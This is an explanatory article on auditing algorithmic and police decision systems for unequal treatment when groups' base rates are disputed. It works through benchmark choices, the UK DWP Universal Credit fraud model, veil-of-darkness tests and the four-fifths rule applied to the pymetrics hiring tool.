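# Auditing AI systems for unequal treatment when base rates are disputed

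## What a bias audit measures, and how a base rate comes to be disputed

A bias audit examines whether a system that makes or recommends decisions about people treats some groups worse than others. Employers use such systems to screen job applicants, courts use them to assess defendants awaiting trial, and governments use them to choose which tax returns and benefit claims to check. Auditors often find a gap between groups, and people then disagree about what it means. The system's operator says that the groups differ in whatever the system predicts. Critics reply that nobody has shown this, or that the records behind the claim are unreliable. Police forces, judges and employers had this argument with their critics long before machine learning, and economists and criminologists devised several statistical tests to settle it. Auditors now apply those tests to AI systems, where the tests' assumptions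 may not hold.

Most of these audits are *behavioural*, meaning the auditor judges the system by its inputs and outputs, without relying on its internal workings. For example, an auditor might send a chatbot the same question under two different names and compare the replies. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, is behavioural because outsiders cannot inspect the platform's recommendation system and have to infer its properties from its responses to controlled accounts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which worked from part of that social network's source code, points out that audits of outputs reveal effects but give only a limited understanding of the mechanism behind them.

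### The basic terms

A *disparity* is a difference between groups in how often a decision or output occurs, whatever its cause. If a lender approves 60% of applicants from one town and 45% from another, that is a disparity, but not necessarily unfair treatment. A group's *base rate* is how often the outcome a system tries to predict actually occurs in that group. If 6 of every 100 claims from self-employed people contain a false statement, the base rate for that group is 6%, whether or not anyone has detected the false statements.

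Many systems score each case by its estimated risk or merit and act when the score passes a set level, called the *threshold*. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a tool from the vendor pymetrics that scores job applicants between 0 and 1 on how they play a set of online games, and recommends those who score above 0.5. The *hit rate* is the share of positive decisions that prove right. If a tax office audits 200 returns and finds errors in 50, its hit rate is 25%.

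Two further terms come from American discrimination law. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of group membership, as when a landlord rejects an applicant because she is a woman. *Disparate impact* is an unjustified difference in results between groups, produced by a rule that need not mention the group. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees, and the company could not show that a diploma was relevant to the job. Because the difference must be unjustified, a disparity alone does not amount to disparate impact.

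*Statistical discrimination* is the use of group membership as evidence about an individual because groups differ on average. An insurer does this when it charges a careful 19-year-old more because 19-year-olds as a group crash more often. Where the law protects the group, the practice is usually disparate treatment even if the averages are accurate.

### An invented benefits system

Suppose a government pays a benefit to 10,000 claimants in group A and 10,000 in group B. A model flags claims that look fraudulent, and investigators check every flagged claim. The model flags 1,000 claims in A, and the investigators confirm 400 as wrongful, a hit rate of 40%. It flags 1,500 in B, and they confirm 525, a hit rate of 35%. Nobody checks the remaining claims, so nobody knows how many are wrongful.

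The model flags 15% of claimants in B and 10% in A. It is unclear whether the model is biased against B, because two incompatible accounts fit every number in the previous paragraph. Both accounts assume that claims come in three kinds. Half of the high-risk claims are wrongful, as are a quarter of the medium-risk claims and 2% of the low-risk ones.

| | Group B, on either account | Group A, if the model is biased | Group A, if the model is even-handed |
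|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk claims | 600, all flagged | 600, all flagged | 600, all flagged |
| Medium-risk claims | 900, all flagged | 900, of which 400 flagged | 400, all flagged |
| Low-risk claims | 8,500, none flagged | 8,500, none flagged | 9,000, none flagged |
| Total flagged | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed as wrongful | 525 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrongful but unflagged | 170 | 295 | 180 |
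| Base rate | 6.95% | 6.95% | 5.8% |

In the account where the model is biased, the two groups are identical, each with a base rate of 6.95%, and the model flags every medium-risk claim in B but misses 500 of the 900 in A. In the account where the model is even-handed, it flags every high-risk and medium-risk claim in both groups, and B gets more flags because it has more medium-risk claims. The accounts differ only in the 9,000 unflagged claims in A, which nobody has checked. These include 295 wrongful claims if the model is biased and 180 if it is even-handed. An outcome test compares hit rates, which are the same in both accounts, so it can't tell the two accounts apart without extra assumptions.

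The data also allow much higher base rates than these. Group A's base rate would be 4% if every unflagged claim in the group were honest, and 94% if every one were wrongful. Common sense rules out most of that range, but the parties dispute common-sense assumptions about which group cheats more.

### The same problem in a real system

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a model for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. Applicants can ask for an advance before their first payment, and the model picks out requests with a high risk of fraud for a member of staff to approve or decline. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, found that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Staff refused flagged requests from the two groups about equally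 often (a ratio of 0.97). The model also flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often.

The department argued that some disparities are to be expected because fraud risk varies by type of claim. It saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but undertook to retrain it. Campaigners and journalists have read the department's analyses of this model very differently. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes the model as "riddled with algorithmic bias". Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covers an earlier internal analysis, from February 2024, released under freedom of information rules.

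Both readings depend on base rates that nobody has measured. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told a parliamentary committee in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the department has no formal programme of random checks to establish what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent. The department instead infers the level of fraud from wider statistics, and its estimate for 2024–25 ranges from zero to £60 million. That range is for all claimants together, before any breakdown by age or nationality.

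The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, also looked into the model. According to its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the department provided information, some of it classified, that satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA also took the department's other safeguards into account and closed the case. Leaving nationality out of the inputs rules out the most direct form of disparate treatment, but it can still leave a disparity, since other facts about a claim can vary with nationality and affect which claims are flagged.

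### Four disputes that people run together

When two parties argue about a gap like this one, they usually disagree in part about the *comparison population*, the people against whom the auditor measures a group's share of decisions. Ridgeway (2007), in *Analysis of Racial Disparities*, studied New York, where police stopped half a million pedestrians in 2006 and 89% of the stops involved nonwhite people. He responded to the claim that this was disproportionate by asking, "disproportionately compared to what?" Researchers had proposed the city's residents, the people whom police arrest, and the people whom witnesses describe as suspects. Ridgeway found that the choice could drastically change the conclusion. In the benefits example, the natural comparison population is all 10,000 claimants in each group, but an official might insist on counting only new claimants, or only those who declare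 earnings from self-employment, and the gap between 10% and 15% could then grow or vanish.

The parties may agree on whom to compare and still disagree about which outcome matters, because "wrongful" covers several things. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) lists DWP's three categories of overpayment: fraud, where the department suspects intent; claimant error, where it does not; and official error, where the state made the mistake. In 2025–26 these came to an estimated £6.8 billion, £2.0 billion and £1.1 billion. If most of the 400 confirmed cases in A were deliberate and most of the 525 in B were mistakes on forms, an auditor could learn little about fraud from the two hit rates. The categories are also open to argument. The head of the National Audit Office has objected since 2018–19 that DWP sometimes blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits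 when it already has that income on record. In hiring, too, the choice of outcome can be disputed. The pymetrics tool learns to distinguish an employer's current staff from random people in the vendor's database, but a person can resemble current staff without doing the job well. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the games predict performance.

The records may also not capture the chosen outcome equally well in each group. DWP counts a flag as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment. Staff do not see the risk rating, and they receive a mixture of high-risk requests and control cases, which discourages them from deferring to the model. Neither precaution would help if staff were quicker to refuse people whose documents looked unfamiliar. In the invented example, if investigators had wrongly confirmed 75 of the claims in B, the true hit rate there would be 30% instead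 of 35%. Unflagged claims are a larger problem because no record exists for most of them. The department sends a random sample of low-risk requests to staff, but its published comparison of groups covers only refusals among high-risk requests.

Finally, people who agree that B's base rate is higher could still disagree about whether the state may use that fact against an individual member of B. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that, if pretrial detention aims to prevent violent crime at a given cost of detention, the best rule applies one risk threshold to everybody. This rule also holds all defendants to the same standard, but it can produce stark racial disparities, and a court that wanted equal detention rates would generally have to set different thresholds by race. The paper also records the objection of Eric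 Holder, a former US Attorney General, that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice", which counts against any statistical risk assessment. A single threshold does not meet this objection, because the risk estimate may already draw on group membership. More data could in principle settle a disagreement about the base rate, but it would not settle whether the state may use that rate against an individual.

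### What an auditor can get access to

The tests that bear on these disputes need different kinds of access. An auditor who sees only the decisions and each person's group can compare decision rates, and comparing them against a reference population is a benchmark test. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) says such rates are common in disparate impact cases partly because they do not depend on outcomes that exist only for the people the system selected. Even group labels can be hard to obtain. About 40% of applicants in the pymetrics data had reported their race, and age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could analyse, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

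Some auditors receive summary tables instead of individual records, or records from which the operator has removed detail to protect privacy. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one for reoffending and one for health coverage, and found that common ways of minimising and anonymising individual records could make the measured gaps badly unreliable.

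Scores also show how far each person was from the threshold, but they can mislead an auditor who treats them as decisions. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, caution that a gap in average scores is only a proxy for a gap in decisions. Two groups can have the same average score but quite different shares above the threshold. An outcome test requires data on later outcomes, such as whether a flagged claim proved wrongful, and so does any comparison of people who share the same true outcome. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that such comparisons took more queries, partly because fewer people qualify for them.

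An auditor who can submit test cases can run a paired test, sending the same case twice and changing only a signal of group membership. Anyone can do this with a public chatbot, but an outsider can hardly file invented claims to test a benefits system.

More queries can improve the measurement of a disparity more than deeper access to a model's internal workings does. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and then trained auditing programs to estimate the gap between two groups in each classifier's average prediction. With reasonably large auditing programs, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access to the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. The experiment covered only the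 size of a gap, and finding its cause is harder.

Outsiders may get very little information. The public register entry for the British model, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, states that the output is a probability of fraud but withholds the model's architecture, its datasets and how often the department uses it. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, what proportion staff had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no rates and said that the department does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a different model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, with staff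 making all the decisions.

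## Comparing decision rates with a reference population

A benchmark test divides a group's share of the decisions by its share of a reference population. Cherkauskas, Engel and Corsaro (2026), in *Understanding Disparities in Policing Outcomes*, call the result a disproportionality index. An index above 1 means the group's share of the decisions is larger than its share of the population. Dividing one group's index by another's gives a disparity ratio. In the invented benefits system, group B makes up 50% of claimants and 60% of flags, so its index is 1.2. Group A's index is 0.8, so the disparity ratio is 1.5, which also equals B's flag rate of 15% divided by A's 10%.

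The hard part is choosing the reference population. It should contain the people who were at risk of the decision, but usually nobody has a list of them. The longest-running argument about this choice concerns the police.

### Whom could the police have stopped?

Journalists and campaigners often use census figures for residents because they are free and easy to find, but these figures can be badly wrong as a reference population. The City of London, the capital's financial district, has around 9,000 residents and about 400,000 daily commuters, according to *A comparison of Project Servator and routine stop and search outcomes*. In Riverside, California, only 56% of the people who received police citations in 2024 gave a local address, as police captain Kevin Townsend notes in *Measuring What Matters in Traffic Stop Analysis*.

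The people at risk of a traffic stop are drivers, and researchers have tried several ways of counting them. Some post observers at busy junctions to record the apparent race of each driver. Others use crash reports. Tregle, Nix and Alpert explain in *Disparity Does Not Mean Bias* (2018) that traffic engineers treat the driver not at fault in a two-car collision as a random draw from the people on the road. Drivers at fault can stand in for those who break traffic law. Observation is expensive, and crash reports do not always include race.

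Researchers also disagree about whether the reference population should be all drivers or only those who commit violations. A guide from the Police Executive Research Forum (PERF) gives the arguments in its appendices. Violators are closer to the people an officer may lawfully pull over. But if almost every driver breaks some minor rule, officers have wide discretion over whom to stop, and all drivers may be the better comparison.

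Researchers can now measure driving directly with data from phones and vehicles. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compares speeding stops in each police beat with how much people drove and sped there. Across ten cities, beats with more non-White residents had, on average, somewhat more speeding stops than driving behaviour would predict (a coefficient of 0.34). Even with driving measured directly, the results varied widely by city, with coefficients from 2.16 in Mesa to −1.18 in Houston, where enforcement was heavier in Whiter areas.

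Many criminologists prefer crime data as a benchmark for pedestrian stops and the use of force. Suspect descriptions from victims and witnesses do not depend on whom the police chose to arrest, although they overrepresent serious crimes, which people are more likely to report. Arrest records are a common benchmark for the use of force because police arrest most of the people they use force on.

### How far the answer moves

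In New York, Ridgeway found that police stopped Black pedestrians 20 to 30% less often than their share of suspect descriptions would predict, and Hispanic pedestrians 5 to 10% more often. He did not conclude from this that police were lenient toward Black pedestrians. Suspect descriptions are a valid benchmark only if suspects of every race are equally exposed to police officers, and he considered every outside benchmark then available questionable.

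He preferred to compare each officer's stops with those that other officers made at similar times and places. Among the 2,756 most active officers, 15 stopped more Black and Hispanic pedestrians than their colleagues did, and 14 stopped fewer. This comparison can expose an unusual officer, but not a habit that the whole force shares. It is also little help when a single model makes all the decisions, because there are no other decision-makers to compare it with.

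Tregle and colleagues applied seven benchmarks to fatal police shootings in the United States. In 2015 police shot dead 259 Black people and 497 White people. The table shows the Black rate divided by the White rate for that year.

| Benchmark | Black rate divided by White rate, 2015 |
|---|---|
| Residents | 3.0 |
| All stops by police | 3.4 |
| Traffic stops | 3.6 |
| Street stops | 2.5 |
| All arrests | 1.4 |
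| Arrests for violent crime | 0.9 |
| Arrests for weapons offences | 0.8 |

The deaths are the same in every row of the table. Tregle and colleagues reject the residential benchmark because most residents were never in a situation where an officer might shoot them. Using arrests instead means assuming that police shoot in response to behaviour that looks imminently dangerous, that crime is a reasonable proxy for such behaviour, and that arrests are a reasonable proxy for crime. They urge caution about these assumptions too. Many fatal shootings begin as traffic stops, domestic disturbances or calls about someone who is mentally ill, and those encounters often end without an arrest.

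Ratcliffe and Hyland (2025), in *Police stops and naïve denominators*, argue that comparing stops with a city's entire population ignores how crime and policing are distributed. The International Association of Chiefs of Police adapted their article for police executives as *Rethinking Racial Disparities in Police Stops*, which concludes that citywide benchmarks overstate bias. Townsend makes the same criticism of the California state board that reports on racial profiling. He cites research in which the gap between Black and White drivers fell from 800% to 58% when the researchers replaced census figures with the demographics of homicide victims. A 58% gap is still large, and it is not obvious why homicide victims should resemble the drivers police could stop.

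Cherkauskas and colleagues report that, over two decades of research, population benchmarks have nearly always shown disparities, while benchmarks that more closely reflect people's risk of police action have typically shown smaller ones or none.

Some defenders of population comparisons don't claim that they prove bias. In litigation over police stops in Philadelphia, ACLU of Pennsylvania (2019) treated the comparison as an inconclusive starting point and went on to consider explanations other than race. Replication Index's blog post *Police Shootings and Race in the United States* (2019) makes a more basic objection to crime benchmarks. It argues that the people police kill come from the population of citizens, so dividing by the number of criminals uses a different population. This is a fair point about what the numbers mean. Comparing population rates shows how much more often one group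 suffers a harm, which matters whatever the cause, but it doesn't show whether officers treat people in the same situation differently.

*Contact Cards in Cincinnati*, a May 2026 report by the campaign group Campaign Zero, still uses population benchmarks but applies them neighbourhood by neighbourhood. It found that police in majority-White neighbourhoods stopped Black pedestrians 4.5 times as often as White people, and that crime rates did not explain why the disparity grew with a neighbourhood's White share of the population. Heavier patrols in high-crime Black neighbourhoods could hardly produce that result. However, Black people stopped in White neighbourhoods may often live elsewhere, and Cherkauskas and colleagues warn that ratios become unstable when a group's share of the benchmark is small.

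### Problems with crime figures as a benchmark

Researchers judge police against crime figures that the police help to produce. In *Differential Policing by Neighborhood*, Baumgartner imagines a city with a mostly Black zone and a mostly White zone, where 10% of people in each zone break the law. Police patrol only the Black zone and arrest every offender they find. Nearly everyone they arrest is Black, although the two groups offend at the same rate and no officer has treated anyone differently because of race. An auditor who used those arrests as a benchmark for later decisions would think nearly all offenders were Black.

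Real patrols can be almost as uneven. In Durham, North Carolina, Davidson, Johnson and Baumgartner (2026) found that some areas had more than 1,000 directed patrols a month while others of similar population had almost none. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) used anonymised phone data to follow nearly 10,000 officers across 21 large American cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each extra percentage point of Black residents, and a disparity remained after the researchers controlled for population density, socioeconomic status and crime-driven demand for policing. These findings make it hard to accept the premise of equal exposure on which a suspect benchmark depends.

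Even accurate crime figures can be the wrong denominator. Ross, Winterhalder and McElreath, in *Racial Disparities in Police Use of Deadly Force Against Unarmed Individuals Persist*, examined a study by Cesario, Johnson and Terrill that divided the number of police killings in each group by a measure of the group's crime. Suppose a fraction α of a group are armed criminals. Police kill an armed criminal with probability φ and an unarmed non-criminal with probability ψ. The number of killings per criminal is then

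φ + ψ(1 − α)/α.

The part of this that comes from unarmed people, ψ(1 − α)/α, shrinks as α rises. A group with a higher crime rate therefore looks better treated than it is. Using crime rates from a 2016 victim survey, Ross and colleagues calculated that the method multiplies the true disparity among unarmed people by about 0.38. If police killed unarmed Black people at 2.6 times the rate for unarmed White people, the method would show no disparity.

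They then analysed the two kinds of killing separately, comparing armed deaths with the number of criminals and unarmed deaths with the number of non-criminals. For armed suspects, they confirmed the earlier finding that killings were roughly in proportion to violent crime. For unarmed people, they found a strong disparity against Black Americans. They assume that everyone armed was a criminal and no one unarmed was, which they concede is unlikely to be exactly true.

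### The benefits system against the same benchmarks

The fraud model raises similar choices about the reference population. Its operator could reasonably argue that the model is meant to detect wrongful claims, so the right benchmark is the people who file them rather than all claimants. The result of the comparison then depends on the base rate of wrongful claims in each group.

| Reference population | B's share of it | Disparity ratio |
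|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 50% | 1.50 |
| Wrongful claims, if base rates are 6.95% in both groups | 50% | 1.50 |
| Wrongful claims, if base rates are 5.8% in A and 6.95% in B | 55% | 1.25 |
| Wrongful claims, if base rates are 8% in A and 12% in B | 60% | 1.00 |

If the base rates are 8% and 12%, there are 800 wrongful claims in A and 1,200 in B. B then accounts for 60% of wrongful claims and 60% of flags, so the disparity disappears. But investigators have confirmed only 400 wrongful claims in A and 525 in B. The other 400 in A and 675 in B would have to be among the unchecked claims, so the operator's defence depends on a guess about them.

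Even if the guess is right, the model flags 600 of the 9,200 honest claimants in A, or 6.5%, and 975 of the 8,800 in B, or 11.1%. An honest person in B is therefore 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation. Ross and colleagues identified this problem with using wrongdoers as the benchmark, which conceals what happens to everyone else.

The test can also go wrong in the other direction. In the even-handed account from the previous section, the base rates are 5.8% and 6.95%, yet the disparity ratio is 1.25. Catching one wrongful claim takes four flags among medium-risk claims and two among high-risk claims. B has more medium-risk claims, so it receives more flags per wrongful claim even though the model applies the same threshold to everyone.

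The operator may have taken its base rates from old case files, which can introduce Baumgartner's problem. Suppose that 10% of claims are wrongful in both groups, and that investigators once checked a random 2,000 claims in A and 3,000 in B. They would have found 200 wrongful claims in A and 300 in B, so B would make up 60% of the known cases. An auditor who used those cases as the benchmark would clear the model. If the developers had also trained the model on those files and counted every unchecked claim as honest, the model would have learned a base rate of 2% for A and 3% for B. The benchmark and the model would then share an error that the audit could not detect.

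### People who never enter the records

Some researchers avoid using an outside population by comparing groups within police records. For example, they might compare how often officers use force on the Black and White people they stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that such comparisons are biased if officers discriminate in choosing whom to stop, because the records omit people whom officers saw but did not stop.

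Imagine that officers encounter 500 Black people and 500 White people. In each group, 100 are involved in something serious and 400 in something trivial. Officers stop everyone in the serious cases. In the trivial cases they stop all of the Black people and none of the White people. They use force in 20% of serious stops and 5% of trivial ones. They therefore use force on 40 of the 500 Black people they encounter (8%) and 20 of the 500 White people (4%). But the records of stops show force in 40 of 500 stops of Black people (8%) and 20 of 100 stops of White people (20%), which makes officers seem gentler with Black people.

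Knox and colleagues proved that, if stops are discriminatory, analysts often cannot determine the true effect of race from the records alone, even among the people whom police stopped. They derived bounds on it instead. When they reanalysed published findings, they showed that the usual estimate can severely understate bias or miss it entirely. The bounds depend on how much bias one assumes in the decision to stop, so anyone who disputes that assumption can also dispute the bounds. According to a later corrigendum by Knox and colleagues, their article set this value at 0.32 for comparisons involving Black civilians, based on a separate analysis.

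The gaps in the records can be very large. Before July 2024, most investigative encounters between New York police and the public went unreported, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*.

Gaebler and co-authors replied in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) that researchers can still answer a narrower question, such as whether a prosecutor discriminates when deciding whether to charge people whom the police have already arrested, perhaps unfairly. If somebody randomly described the arrested person in each file as Black or White before the prosecutor read it, any difference in charging rates would be the prosecutor's own discrimination, however the police had chosen whom to arrest. Without such an experiment, a researcher could still estimate the difference from ordinary records if they knew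 enough about each case that, among arrested people with similar files, race was unrelated to anything else that might sway the prosecutor.

The two papers are largely about different quantities. Knox and colleagues wanted the effect of race on a whole encounter, in which an officer decides whether to stop someone and then whether to use force, and sees much that never gets recorded. The prosecutor comes in later and works mainly from a file. An AI model depends even more on recorded information, because it can respond only to its inputs, and the operator can store all of them. An auditor with those inputs could find out how the model treats the people who reach it, but not whether the process that brought them to it was fair.

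The same reasoning applies to staff who act on a model's output. DWP found that its staff refused flagged requests from non-UK and UK nationals at about the same rate. If the model had flagged non-UK nationals on weaker grounds, even-handed staff should have refused their requests less often, so equal refusal rates would suggest that staff treated them more harshly. We therefore can't interpret the refusal rates without first knowing whether the flags were fair.

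### Estimating the missing population

Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, tried to work out who was missing from the records. They studied arrests in Chicago and Seattle, where some officers make more arrests per shift than others on the same assignment. They assumed that officers on the same assignment encounter the same potential arrests, and that the most active officer would arrest anyone another officer would. If both assumptions hold, the most active officers' arrestees have the same racial mix as everyone at risk of arrest. Black civilians were 56% of all arrestees, but a smaller share of those arrested by officers who made more arrests. The researchers estimated that Black civilians were about 49% of potential arrestees.

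Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black civilians and about 2.85% of arrests of Black civilians, a gap of 0.55 percentage points. To correct this, one needs to know how often officers arrest non-Black potential arrestees compared with Black ones:

(44% ÷ 51%) ÷ (56% ÷ 49%) ≈ 0.755.

In a pool of Black potential arrestees large enough to produce 100 arrests, officers would use force in 2.85 of those arrests on average. An equally large pool of non-Black potential arrestees would produce only 75.5 arrests, and officers would use force in 2.3% of them, or 1.74. The gap is therefore 1.1 percentage points, twice the gap in the records.

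Goncalves and colleagues tested their two assumptions jointly and could not reject them. About 70% of the corrected gap remained when they compared people of the same gender, age and type of offence, which they regard as a sign that discrimination by officers plays an important part. This remaining gap would measure the causal effect of race only if the people compared did not differ in any other relevant way. The method compares officers on the same assignment, so it leaves out any disparity caused by where a department sends its patrols. The correction does not always reverse a result. The economist Roland Fryer had found that Black civilians were, if anything, less likely to be shot at by police in comparable encounters, and Goncalves and colleagues estimate that a similar correction would shrink that gap but not reverse it.

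The authors suggest that the approach could work wherever officials, such as caseworkers in social services, have discretion over who appears in the data. But a benefits department can more simply check a random sample of the people it did not flag because, unlike a police force, it has a list of everyone it could have investigated.

### The veil of darkness

Another test, for police traffic stops, avoids outside benchmarks. Grogger and Ridgeway proposed it in 2006 and called it the veil of darkness. An officer can usually see a driver's race more easily by day than by night. If officers use race to decide whom to stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight than in darkness.

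The test compares stops in daylight and darkness only within the *inter-twilight period*, the range of clock times at which it is light in some seasons and dark in others. This restriction is needed because different people drive at noon and at midnight. At 6.30 in the evening, for example, many of the same commuters are driving home in June and in December. Suppose that at this hour 300 of 1,000 daylight stops involve Black drivers, against 250 of 1,000 stops after dark. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are 300 to 700 in daylight and 250 to 750 in darkness, an odds ratio of about 1.29. The auditor doesn't need to know what share of drivers are Black, as long as that share is the same in daylight and darkness. In practice, researchers use a regression that also adjusts for the exact time, the day of the week and the season. The Stanford Open Policing Project's *Tutorials* include code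 for the test, using Philadelphia's traffic stops as the example.

The test's two main assumptions are that darkness makes race harder to see and that the racial mix of people who drive and break traffic law at a given hour does not change with the light. Cherkauskas and colleagues point out that street lighting can weaken the effect of darkness, as can tinted windows, which may hide a driver's race even by day. If officers can identify race almost as well at night as by day, the test will find little difference even when they discriminate heavily. Officers might also guess a driver's race from the car or the neighbourhood, which darkness does not hide. Cherkauskas and colleagues add that a positive result could still reflect changes in where officers work, what they enforce or how people drive. The result applies only to stops in the inter-twilight period.

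An auditor can create a better veil for a model. Suppose the benefits model receives each claimant's group as an input. The auditor could score the same 20,000 claims twice, once with the group recorded and once with it hidden. Because the claims are identical, the auditor doesn't have to assume that the mix stays the same. If flags in B fell from 1,500 to 1,200 and flags in A stayed at 1,000, the auditor could say that 300 of B's flags depended on the model having the group as an input. This is a causal claim about the deployed model, and it requires no base rate.

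The other premise, that the signal is hidden, can still fail. A postcode, a surname or the language of a supporting document may reveal the group after the auditor has blanked the obvious field. Such a test might also find little. For example, if nationality is not a risk factor in DWP's model, as the IMA concluded, hiding nationality would leave the whole disparity in place.

A blank field can also affect the score. If claims with missing information were often fraudulent in the training data, the model may treat a blank as a sign of fraud, and the second set of scores will reflect both this effect and the loss of the signal. Retraining the model without the field avoids this problem but produces a different model from the one in use.

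An auditor who cannot rescore claims might look for cases where the field is empty. This is closer to the original police test and has the same weakness, since people who leave a question blank may differ from those who answer it. A department could run a better test on the staff who review flagged claims by hiding the claimant's name and nationality in a random half of cases and comparing the refusal rates. Hiding these details would be hard when reviewers have to check a passport.

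## Deciding which differences between applicants to adjust for

An employer has a list of everyone who applied for a job, so an auditor of a hiring tool knows who was at risk of rejection, whereas researchers studying police stops have to guess who was at risk of being stopped. The auditor still has to decide which applicants to compare. An audit could compare all Black applicants with all White applicants, or only people who sought the same job, or only people with similar qualifications. Narrower comparisons adjust for more of the differences between groups, which can keep a fair tool from looking biased but can also hide bias if the audit adjusts for too much.

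### Four million applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. These came from 3.4 million people, who applied to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics uses online games to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and planning ability, and trains each client's model on the results of at least 50 people who already do the job. It also aims to remove bias from each model.

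On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. A typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, more than recruiters could read, so the researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection, although they could not see how each employer used the recommendations.

### The four-fifths rule

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against employment discrimination, has long used a rule of thumb for deciding when a gap in hiring deserves scrutiny. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get through. The *impact ratio* divides that rate, s₁, by the rate of the most selected group, s₂:

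r = s₁ / s₂.

A ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is large enough to matter in practice. Bommasani and colleagues also require the gap to be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down easily to chance. If the groups have n₁ and n₂ applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined, the test statistic is

z = (s₂ − s₁) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

A gap counts as *adverse impact* if r is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio r is 0.75 and z is about 2.1, so the gap counts as adverse impact. With only 40 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, z would be about 1.3 and the gap could easily be due to chance. The rule compares raw selection rates and doesn't adjust for qualifications.

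### Pooled and separate comparisons

In pymetrics applications from people who reported their race, the models recommended 58.3% of those from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had reached the same result earlier.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that this calculation is improper, or at least incomplete, because regulators designed the rule to detect discrimination by a single employer and apply it job by job. Pooling jobs can hide a gap that exists in every job, as these invented numbers show.

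| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 240 of 300 (80%) | 392 of 700 (56%) | 0.70 |
| Bank analyst | 280 of 700 (40%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 476 of 1,000 (47.6%) | 0.92 |

Both positions fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures pass. Most of the Black applicants applied to the warehouse, where the tool recommends most people, which raises their overall recommendation rate. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out when positions are combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary of the study, describes a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs.

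Pooling applicants for different positions can also create a gap. Suppose the tool recommended 80% of warehouse applicants and 40% of bank applicants, whatever their race, and that 700 of 1,000 White applicants but 300 of 1,000 Black applicants chose the warehouse. The pooled rates would be 68% and 52%, a ratio of 0.76, although nobody's chances at either position depended on race.

When the researchers tested each pymetrics position separately, many showed adverse impact. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

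| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction is necessary because, with hundreds of tests, about one comparison in twenty would reach a z of 1.96 by chance even if no position had a real gap. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sets a stricter standard so that, on average, no more than 5% of the positions it flags are false alarms. A remaining weakness is that the test compares each group with whichever group did best at that position, which makes chance gaps look somewhat larger.

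The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (The Stanford HAI summary mistakenly gives the share of applications, rounded to 26%, as a share of applicants.) If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. After correction, adverse impact against Black applicants appeared in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

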